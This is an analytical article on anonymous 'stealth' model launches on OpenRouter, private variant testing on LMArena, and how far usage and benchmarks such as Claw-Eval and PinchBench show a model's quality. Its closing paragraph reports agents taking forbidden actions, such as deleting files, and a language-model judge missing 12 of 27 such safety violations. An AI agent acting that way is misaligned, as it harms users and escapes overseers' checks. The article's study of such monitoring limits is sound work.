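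OpenRouter has since added notes to its pages naming the makers of several other models. Polaris Alpha was an early version of GPT-5.1. Sherlock Think Alpha and Sherlock Dash Alpha were both xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning on and off respectively. Bert-Nebulon Alpha was Mistral Large 3, and Andromeda Alpha was a small Nvidia model for reading images. The two Sonoma models have no such note, but *What Are Stealth Models?*, a blog post by the software company GitKraken, identifies them as xAI's Grok 4 Fast.

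### The launches of 2026

Zhipu AI's Pony Alpha appeared in February, followed by Aurora Alpha, a fast reasoning model whose maker OpenRouter has not named. OpenRouter announced Elephant Alpha on 13 April, after Xiaomi's two models, according to *Elephant Alpha* by AI Engineer Programming. It had 100 billion parameters and was meant to answer quickly with few tokens. GitKraken identifies it as Ling 2.6 Flash, part of a model family developed by the Chinese company Ant Group.

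Owl Alpha followed on 28 April, according to Design for Online's *Owl Alpha*. Like Hunter Alpha, it had a million-token window and a description that mentioned OpenClaw. A June ranking put it at about 5 trillion tokens. Owl Alpha's developer is unknown. The news site OfficeChai treated it as OpenRouter's own model, which is very probably a mistake. The mistake is easy to make because OpenRouter's pages list the model under the company's own name, beside products it did build. But OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026) states that the company "does not develop any Stealth Models". The agreement dates from September, after Owl Alpha's launch, but makes no exception for older models.

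Ox Alpha attracted far more attention. It appeared on 20 August on both OpenRouter and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. OpenCode promised a free week and advertised capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026). This capacity was about ten times what all of OpenRouter's models handled in a day that month, but Ox Alpha's total usage is not known.

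On 26 August, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, confirmed in its post *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash* that Ox Alpha was a preview of that model and said the preview had run entirely on Chinese AI chips. Zhipu may therefore have wanted to test or show off the chips as much as the model. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) had traced Ox Alpha to Zhipu's GLM-5.3 line on 23 August by comparing its settings with those of 422 listed models and then checking its tokenizer.

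GLM-5.3-Flash kept its users better than Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro had. In early November, about ten weeks after its release, it was fourth on OpenRouter's weekly chart with 12.1 trillion tokens. MiMo-V2-Pro had 32.6 billion a similar time after its release, although Xiaomi had replaced it by then.

OpenRouter's *Stealth* page for anonymous models lists Crouton Alpha, a lightweight model for repetitive agent work, from 3 November without naming its maker. Crouton Alpha ranked eighth in about its first week, with 5.1 trillion tokens. Hunter Alpha had ranked seventh in its first calendar week with only 0.67 trillion, so token counts from different months are a poor guide to which launch was more successful. The daily rate that probably put Hunter Alpha first in March would not have put it in the top ten in November.

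### What was routine and what was unusual

The table lists the known launches. Access was free in every case where the price is known. OpenRouter or the maker has confirmed each model's identity, except for those marked "secondhand" and Horizon Beta, whose maker is inferred from Horizon Alpha's.

| Codename | Listed | Maker and model | Time to disclosure | Prompt data | Known usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
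| Quasar Alpha | 3 April 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 11 days | Logged by lab and OpenRouter | First in programming for several days |
| Optimus Alpha | 10 April 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 4 days | Logged by lab | – |
| Cypher Alpha | 1 July 2025 | Not named | – | Logged, possible training | – |
| Horizon Alpha, Horizon Beta | From 30 July 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 family | At most 29 days (Alpha) | Logged for training | – |
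| Sonoma Sky, Sonoma Dusk | 2025 | xAI, Grok 4 Fast (secondhand) | – | Logged for training | – |
| Andromeda Alpha | 2025 | Nvidia, Nemotron Nano 2 VL | – | Logged to improve model and services | – |
| Polaris Alpha | 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.1 | – | Logged, may improve model | – |
| Sherlock Think, Sherlock Dash | 2025 | xAI, Grok 4.1 Fast | – | Logged, may improve model | – |
| Bert-Nebulon Alpha | 2025 | Mistral, Large 3 | – | Logged, may improve model | – |
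| Pony Alpha | February 2026 | Zhipu, GLM-5 (secondhand) | 5 days | Logged, may improve model | – |
| Aurora Alpha | Early 2026 | Not named | – | Logged, may improve model | – |
| Hunter Alpha | 11 March 2026 | Xiaomi, MiMo-V2-Pro | 7 days | Logged, may improve model | Over 1 trillion in a week |
| Healer Alpha | March 2026 | Xiaomi, MiMo-V2-Omni | About a week | Logged, may improve model | Far less than Hunter Alpha |
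| Elephant Alpha | 13 April 2026 | Ant Group, Ling 2.6 Flash (secondhand) | – | May be logged and used | – |
| Owl Alpha | 28 April 2026 | Not named | – | May be logged and used | About 5 trillion in a June ranking |
| Ox Alpha | 20 August 2026 | Zhipu, GLM-5.3-Flash | 6 days | Retained, no training | – |
| Crouton Alpha | 3 November 2026 | Not named | – | May be retained, no training | 5.1 trillion in a week |

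Most of what users noticed about Hunter Alpha was normal for a stealth model. Its maker was revealed after seven days, a typical wait, and its logging notice was standard. A free million-token context window is rare among models in general, but several earlier stealth models had offered free windows at least as long. Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha had 1 million tokens, the Sherlock models 1.8 million, and the Sonoma models 2 million.

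Unlike OpenRouter's descriptions of the earlier models, Hunter Alpha's gave a parameter count. That count, one trillion, was one of the two figures that made people think of DeepSeek V4. The description was also the first to mention OpenClaw, the application that then supplied most of the model's traffic. No earlier stealth model is known to have led OpenRouter's overall usage chart.

Xiaomi, a phone manufacturer, was also an unusual company to launch a model anonymously. The companies known to have done so before it were OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral and Zhipu, all better established in AI models. GitKraken describes stealth launches as free marketing without the baggage of a company's reputation. Anonymity probably helped Xiaomi more than it would have helped OpenAI, whose name attracts users anyway. The effect didn't last, because by August some testers suspected that Xiaomi had made Ox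 Alpha.

OpenRouter has tightened its terms since March. Under the September agreement, a provider may train on users' content only if the model's listing discloses this, and only to improve that stealth model. OpenRouter replaces each user's identity with a code and forbids providers from identifying users. But users must guarantee they have the right to submit everything they send, which makes them responsible for other people's data in their prompts.

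### Anonymous testing on LMArena

Companies also test unnamed models on LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that ranks players from their match results. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by d points should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time, and an 11-point lead about 52%.

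Arena is a fairer blind test than Hunter Alpha's week on OpenRouter because it hides both models' names until the vote and charges visitors for neither. Hunter Alpha's users knew they were choosing a free, anonymous model over named competitors, most of which charged. But Arena voters usually compare short conversations, while OpenRouter's users ran agents on real tasks.

Private tests are common on Arena. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300, alongside more than 400 public models. Under the current procedure, described in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena gives the unreleased model an anonymous label, collects at least 1,000 votes unless the company withdraws the model sooner, reports the result privately and removes the model. A company may test several variants.

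Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this lets large companies choose their scores. In a sample of Arena's comparisons from January to March 2025, they found ten private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which tested them shortly before releasing Llama 4. Meta had 16 more on Arena's separate vision leaderboard. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

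Their main argument is that if a company tests N variants and publishes only the best score, that score will on average be too high, even if all the variants are equally good. Each score is partly luck, because it depends on which visitors happened to vote. With normally distributed scores, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 about 2.2.

The number of points this adds depends on how widely the scores are spread, and the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Those gains would require standard deviations of roughly 65 and 27 points, respectively. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the effect disappears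 as new votes come in.

Arena's estimate is reasonable for luck alone. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes, the best of 27 would score about 22 points too high. Real differences between variants raise the winner's score further, and new votes don't remove that gain. Arena sees this as a benefit because companies release the version people prefer. Singh and colleagues object that competitors with only one attempt are at a disadvantage, and that the winning variant may suit Arena's visitors without being better in general.

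The researchers also tested the effect directly. They submitted the same Cohere model twice under different labels, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena answered, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a company can exploit that noise if it can discard the lower score. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

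Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that any company could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. Yet it promised to "explicitly state" in future that companies may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier policy was unclear about this. The current policy does state it, and marks the score of any model tested anonymously as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. Arena has not adopted the researchers' main recommendation, that it publish every private score permanently.

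New votes also can't help if the company releases a different model from the one it tested. Meta's "experimental" Llama 4 Maverick turned out to be a version customised to appeal to human voters. Willison quotes Arena's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer". Xiaomi did disclose that Hunter Alpha was an early build, so readers of its announcement knew the usage record belonged to a different version.

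### Does the same selection affect gateways?

A company that launches a model anonymously can decide later whether to claim it. NDTV's *Mysterious 'Hunter Alpha' AI Goes Viral* gives the lower risk to a company's reputation as one reason for silent launches, and GitKraken notes that a company can quietly switch off a model that performs badly or costs too much to run. OpenRouter's agreement lets a provider ask for its model to be removed at any time, and does not guarantee that users will ever learn who made it. If companies mostly claim their successes, the stealth models with known makers will look better than stealth models as a whole.

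Fewer models are unclaimed than GitKraken's count suggests. GitKraken counts 19 stealth models up to Ox Alpha and says that eight were never disclosed, but its own list has only seven without a named maker. The table above also has 19 models up to Ox Alpha, so the two lists probably cover the same models. If so, four of the seven are Quasar Alpha, Optimus Alpha and the two Horizon models, all of which came from OpenAI. The other three are Cypher Alpha, Aurora Alpha and Owl Alpha, whose makers may have come forward somewhere less visible.

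An unclaimed model hasn't necessarily failed. Owl Alpha, which is unclaimed, processed 5 trillion tokens, several times Hunter Alpha's total for its anonymous week. Its maker may have been dissatisfied with the quality or cost despite the high usage, or may have released the model later without mentioning the codename.

Xiaomi doesn't appear to have hidden a failure. It claimed Healer Alpha on the same day as Hunter Alpha, even though far fewer people had used Healer Alpha. However, Xiaomi publicised Hunter Alpha's first place, and it could also have tested another model under a codename it never claimed.

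Companies have tested variants on OpenRouter too, but the known cases involve only two at a time, such as Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha. Random error matters less in a count of hundreds of billions of tokens than in a few thousand votes, but a launch can still benefit from good timing. Hunter Alpha arrived while OpenClaw was growing fast and three weeks before Alibaba's free Qwen3.6 Plus. A company that launched several models and publicised only the luckiest would make demand look higher than it was.

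Outsiders can check for this more easily on OpenRouter than on Arena, because OpenRouter publishes a model's usage while the model is still anonymous. Anyone with an API key could use its daily data to compare the unclaimed models with the claimed ones, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

The September agreement forbids users to "publicly disseminate confidential technical information regarding the performance" of stealth models. It doesn't define "confidential", so it is unclear whether the ban covers ordinary benchmark results. Under a broad reading, the public would not have seen a useful correction about Ox Alpha. The developer Ben Davis first reported that it scored above 80% on ten tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, against 65% for Claude Fable 5, and warned that the sample was small. When he ran the full set, according to SiliconANGLE, Ox Alpha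 scored about the same as a mid-level setting of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had beaten easily on the first ten tasks.

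## What can an unbranded launch show about a model?

Hunter Alpha's launch was more useful for finding technical faults than for measuring quality. Usage of a model with no company name should depend less on reputation and more on how well the model works. But Hunter Alpha was also free and new, many people took it for DeepSeek's, and its listing was aimed at OpenClaw users. Nobody can tell how much of its trillion tokens of usage came from each of these and how much from the missing name. Benchmarks from the same spring put MiMo-V2-Pro among the better models, though not first.

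### The case for hiding the name

Reputation may well influence which models developers choose. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily usage on OpenRouter and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took usage from Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it came out, but not visibly from GPT-4o or DeepSeek. Fradkin suggests that people willing to pay for the best coding model were already using Sonnet, or that some Sonnet users were loyal to the brand. The usage data fit both explanations. An anonymous release could help to decide between them, because people can't choose a model out of loyalty to a brand they don't recognise.

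The other argument is that real work exposes faults that benchmarks miss. By the earlier estimate, OpenClaw alone sent Hunter Alpha about 12 million requests. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 requests would have turned up more than 100 times in that traffic, while a benchmark with a few hundred tasks would probably miss it. Benchmarks can also be narrow. Kilo Code's *PinchBench 2.0 is here* describes how the company compared its OpenClaw benchmark with more than 780 examples from its own website of what people do with OpenClaw. The company then expanded the benchmark from 23 tasks to 148, adding tasks that involve server logs, council meetings and contracts, among other things.

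But only the first argument requires anonymity. Users give named models the same real tasks, and Xiaomi could evidently already attract heavy use under its own name. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) put Xiaomi at 27.2% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2026, behind DeepSeek at 31.1%. These figures cover only the ten most-used open models each month and don't separate free usage from paid.

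### What else changed along with the name

Measuring the effect of hiding the name would require comparing the same model with and without its name, under otherwise identical conditions. The closest available comparison uses the estimates from earlier sections.

| | Free | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Hunter Alpha: 275–300 billion tokens a day in its last days | Never offered |
| Named | MiMo-V2-Pro: 684 billion a day at its peak | MiMo-V2-Pro: 86 billion a day, 6–12 April |

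Usage changed far more when the model went from free to paid than when it gained a name. But the model itself, its promotion and its competition also changed between these stages. There is also no data on an anonymous, paid version, so there is no way to tell whether people would have chosen Hunter Alpha if they had to pay for it.

Healer Alpha was also free, anonymous and new, but it was used far less than Hunter Alpha. Hunter Alpha's larger context window and better fit with agents could explain the difference, but so could the mention of OpenClaw and the DeepSeek rumour, which are not qualities of the model.

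The rumour also undermined the blind test. When people mistakenly believed they were trying DeepSeek V4, their choice reflected DeepSeek's reputation as well as the model's performance.

OpenRouter's own researchers have excluded some free usage from their comparisons. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which analyses more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, leaves xAI out of its chart of programming requests because xAI had offered its models for free for a time. It also excludes free launch access from its ranking of reasoning models. Applying the same rule to Hunter Alpha would exclude all of its usage.

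### How MiMo-V2-Pro did on benchmarks

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave MiMo-V2-Pro a score of 49 on its Intelligence Index. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports that the version of the index used at the time averaged 10 benchmarks, including tests of economically useful work, reasoning and recalling facts without guessing. The top score when that version came out was 51. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index around nine evaluations (Raschka, *AA Intelligence Index*), so the 49 is not comparable with current scores.

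On 18 March, Xiaomi said the model ranked eighth in the world on the index. Two days later, Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026) put it tenth, one point behind Zhipu's GLM-5. New entries or a different way of counting a model's variants could explain the difference.

The same article reports that MiMo-V2-Pro trailed Claude Sonnet 4.6 on GDPval-AA, which rates models on realistic work tasks, with an Elo score of 1426 to Sonnet's 1633. On the usual Elo scale, Sonnet would win about 77% of direct comparisons. Xiaomi had reported that early testers consistently preferred its model to Sonnet 4.6 in most scenarios, but it didn't say how many testers there were or what they tried. MiMo-V2-Pro's clearest advantage was price. Running the full index cost Artificial Analysis $348 with MiMo-V2-Pro and $2,486 with Claude Opus 4.6.

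Xiaomi itself reported the scores on two benchmarks for agents, ClawEval and PinchBench. On ClawEval, it gave MiMo-V2-Pro 61.5 and both Claude models 66.3, and described its model as "approaching Opus 4.6". In April, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, published the benchmark's design and a new set of results. MiMo-V2-Pro attempted 199 tasks, of which 161 involved office work across simulated services and 38 were consultations with a simulated client. The benchmark scores each attempt as

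score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness), where α + β = 1.

Completion measures how much of the task the agent finished, and robustness measures how well it recovers when a tool fails. The rest of the score is multiplied by the safety score, so an agent that takes a forbidden action gets zero even if its work is good. Each model tries every task three times, and an attempt passes if it scores above 0.75.

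MiMo-V2-Pro passed 152 of the 199 tasks at least once, but only 115 all three times. Opus 4.6 passed 164 at least once and 140 all three times. Xiaomi's model passed 37 tasks only some of the time, compared with 24 for Opus. Its average score was only 3.4 points below that of Opus, so "approaching" fairly describes its typical work but overstates its reliability, which matters more for an agent that runs unattended. Xiaomi doesn't say which measure or version of the benchmark its 61.5 refers to.

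| Test | MiMo-V2-Pro | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawEval, March | 61.5 | 66.3 | 66.3 | Xiaomi |
| Claw-Eval, average score | 77.0 | 80.4 | 81.4 | Ye and colleagues |
| Claw-Eval, passed at least once | 76.4% | 82.4% | 82.9% | Ye and colleagues |
| Claw-Eval, passed all three times | 57.8% | 70.4% | 67.8% | Ye and colleagues |
| PinchBench, average | 81.0 | 81.5 | 79.2 | Xiaomi |

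Claw-Eval is probably not fully independent of Xiaomi. Its authors give university affiliations, but *MiMo-V2.6* (Qiao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) lists five of their names, including Bowen Ye and Lei Li, among the core contributors to a later Xiaomi model. *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (Yue, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists three of the Claw-Eval names as contributors to an earlier one. This much overlap is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but there is no sign that it helped Xiaomi's scores. The April results are less favourable to MiMo-V2-Pro than Xiaomi's own figures, and the tasks and code are public, so others can repeat the test.

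PinchBench is weaker evidence. *Claw-some AI Agent Testing* describes it as a way to help people choose a model for OpenClaw and names Kilo Code, one of Xiaomi's five launch partners, as its maker. The version in use in March had 23 tasks, graded by a script, a language model or both. Each task was worth more than four points out of 100, so the half-point gap between MiMo-V2-Pro and Opus 4.6 was about a ninth of one task. Kilo Code later acknowledged that at least one task in this version was practically impossible, and that grading sometimes began before the record of the agent's work was complete, which made some scores wrong without anyone noticing.

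PinchBench scores from late March also suggest that the benchmark didn't reliably separate strong models from weaker ones. A comment on Product Hunt lists the best results as 90.5% for GPT-5.4, 90.0% for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and 89.1% for a Qwen model with 397 billion. Xiaomi quotes average scores, so its figures aren't comparable with these.

All of these scores are listed under the name MiMo-V2-Pro, not Hunter Alpha. But in its developer documentation, Xiaomi follows its claims about the two agent benchmarks with a picture that includes Hunter Alpha, which it explains is an early anonymous version. The anonymous build was therefore probably tested on at least one benchmark. The text gives no separate score for it, so it is unclear whether any of the published numbers are Hunter Alpha's.

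High usage was a poor guide to quality that month. DeepSeek V3.2 came third on OpenRouter's weekly chart for 9 to 15 March, ahead of Sonnet 4.6. In the Claw-Eval results, Sonnet 4.6 came second out of 14 models and DeepSeek V3.2 came twelfth, passing 40.2% of tasks on all three attempts. Developers may have had good reasons for choosing DeepSeek, such as its price. Usage depends on quality, cost and convenience, and Hunter Alpha had a great advantage on cost.

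### How developers choose models on OpenRouter

Fradkin collected daily OpenRouter token counts for 249 models from 11 January to 11 April 2025 and examined the launches of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three gained users quickly and levelled off within a few weeks, even though Google had little reputation for leading models at the time. A fast start is therefore normal for a good new model, whether or not it carries a known name.

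The launches differed in where the usage came from. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced its predecessor. The two Gemini models gained usage without any obvious loss elsewhere, which Fradkin interprets as growth in the market. Hunter Alpha looks more like the Gemini launches. In its first calendar week, usage of MiniMax M2.5 fell only slightly and that of Step 3.5 Flash rose sharply. A weekly comparison can hide switching between smaller models, but there was no widespread drop in usage of Hunter Alpha's rivals.

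Fradkin's method works only if nothing else of similar importance happened at the same time as the launch. The example given of a violation is a large app starting to use OpenRouter, and OpenClaw's growth in March 2026 was that kind of event. The launch itself must also not have brought people to OpenRouter or driven them away, and a rumour about DeepSeek's next model could well have brought some. OpenRouter was much smaller in April 2025, when it handled just over 250 billion tokens a day in total, less than Hunter Alpha alone probably processed daily at the end of its anonymous week.

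Developers also tend to use several models at once, which economists call multi-homing. Fradkin found a mix of models in all four apps examined, including the coding agents Cline and Roo Code, where Optimus Alpha, the anonymous build of GPT-4.1, had substantial usage. A developer who sent Hunter Alpha a million tokens may have kept a paid model for their most important work. We can't tell from token counts whether a developer did this or switched completely.

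Aubakirova and colleagues had more detailed data. Three of the five researchers work at OpenRouter, and they used records of billions of individual requests over about two years, focusing on the 13 months to November 2025. The records include each request's time, model, token counts and tool use, but not its text. Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more usage. If that relationship held across the whole price range, a model at a tenth of another's price would have about 12 to 16% more usage.

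By contrast, MiMo-V2-Pro's daily usage fell by nearly 90% when free access ended. The two findings are compatible. The study compares different models, and better models usually cost more, so quality hides much of the effect of price. It also can't represent a price of zero on its logarithmic scale. Fradkin points out that measuring how demand responds to price requires price changes within a single model. The end of Xiaomi's free offer was one such change, but Alibaba's launch on the same day makes it impossible to isolate the effect of price. Aubakirova and colleagues themselves describe hobbyists as very sensitive to cost, and many OpenClaw users were probably hobbyists.

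Their retention figures are more relevant to what one week can show. They grouped users by the month in which they first used a model and counted how many were active in later months. About 40% of the people who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month, a far higher share than in later groups. Gemini 2.0 Flash's fast start did not predict whether people would stay. It was one of Fradkin's examples of rapid adoption and soon had more usage than any of the models in that comparison, but in every group, many users quickly stopped using it.

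Hunter Alpha was available for a week, and Xiaomi began replacing MiMo-V2-Pro five weeks after its release, so neither lasted long enough for a five-month figure. OpenRouter could follow the same accounts from Hunter Alpha to MiMo-V2-Pro and then to MiMo-V2.5, but has not published such an analysis. The analysis would still miss anyone who moved to Xiaomi's own subscriptions. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their data, which come from one platform and exclude companies' internal systems and models that people run themselves.

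### What a cleaner test would need

To test the name's effect properly, OpenRouter would list one fixed build twice, once under Xiaomi's name and once under a codename, and randomly assign each account to see only one listing. Price, context window, description and speed would be the same for both, so any consistent difference in usage would come from the name. Accounts from the same company should all see the same listing, since employees talk to each other.

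This would not need an unrealistic number of people. Suppose that 10% of accounts would try the anonymous listing (p₁) and 11% the named one (p₂). For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of accounts in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

or about 15,000. OpenRouter already had millions of users in 2025.

The model's identity would be harder to keep secret, because anyone with access to the named listing could publish its tokenizer counts, and others could then use them to recognise the anonymous listing within minutes. The first days would therefore give the cleanest data. OpenRouter could also ask a sample of users who they thought had made the model, and analyse those with a firm guess separately.

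Half of each group should pay for access. No stealth model with a known price has charged users, so nobody knows how many people would pay an unnamed company that logs their prompts. Giving every account the same small credit would let people try the model first. Their spending after the credit ran out would be better evidence of the model's value than any amount of free usage.

A few heavy users can dominate a token total, so the results should also include how many accounts tried the model, how many tokens the median account used, and how many accounts came back after a week and after a month.

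Usage would still not show whether the model completed its tasks. *RealClawBench* (2026) describes one way to measure that, which is to turn real OpenClaw sessions into 281 repeatable tasks, restore the files the agent needs, give it 600 seconds and check the result with a fixed program rather than another model. With success rates, developers could also compare the cost of a completed task. At list prices without caching, the 40-step task from earlier costs about a third as much with MiMo-V2-Pro as with Sonnet 4.6. MiMo-V2-Pro would therefore be cheaper per completed task unless it succeeded less than about a third as often, not counting the time people spend dealing with failures.

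Hiding the name hardly matters for this part of the test, because a brand doesn't influence a program that checks a file. Outsiders can also run this part without the maker's help. Hugging Face's *ox-alpha* page lists Ox Alpha's results from 21 and 22 August on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of command-line tasks. Zhipu identified the model several days later.

Finally, before seeing the results, the company would have to commit to publishing them. It could give OpenRouter its list of measures and a date for revealing its name, and OpenRouter would publish both even if the model did badly. Under OpenRouter's current terms, however, a provider can withdraw a stealth model without ever being named.

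### What the launch could measure

Some technical questions, such as how well the service handled load, don't depend on why people chose Hunter Alpha. NC-Bench (2026), a site that publishes logs of short tests of language models, sent Hunter Alpha a one-line reading question at 21:57 UTC on 11 March, and the answer began after 0.8 seconds. When it sent the same question at 00:01 and 00:09, the answers took 84 and 65 seconds to begin. All three answers were correct. Each time, the model finished within about two to four seconds of starting to write, so the delay was probably caused by a queue rather than a slower model. Three requests can't establish how common such delays were, but Xiaomi could see them across all its traffic and work out how much capacity a public launch would need.

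In the same logs, the question was 51 tokens long by OpenRouter's general count but 2,094 by the model's own. The provider had apparently added about 2,000 tokens of hidden instructions to every request, which would also explain how the chatbot knew its codename. Users were therefore testing the model together with those instructions, and a developer who later called MiMo-V2-Pro without them might have got different behaviour.

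Tool-call failures are just as easy to count. Xiaomi could calculate what share of tool requests had a missing field or named a tool that didn't exist, and compare the rate between OpenClaw and Kilo Code or from one day's build to the next. The missing name wouldn't bias these rates, but the mix of users would, because a model that works well in OpenClaw may fail in software that few users had that week.

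Xiaomi could compare error rates at 20,000, 200,000 and 800,000 tokens to see how the model handles long contexts, but the longest sessions are often also the hardest, so a higher rate could come from either the length or the difficulty. Replaying the same step with a shortened history would help to separate the two. A free week with a million-token window was a good way to collect sessions long enough for this test.

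It is much harder to tell from logs whether an agent did something it shouldn't have. Ye and colleagues gave a language model the full transcripts of agents' work and the grading code, and it still missed 12 of 27 safety violations. Adding the services' records didn't help. Simple rules caught all 27, but only because people had written down in advance which actions each task forbade. Hunter Alpha's users gave no such list, so when an agent deleted a file, Xiaomi often couldn't know whether the user wanted that.
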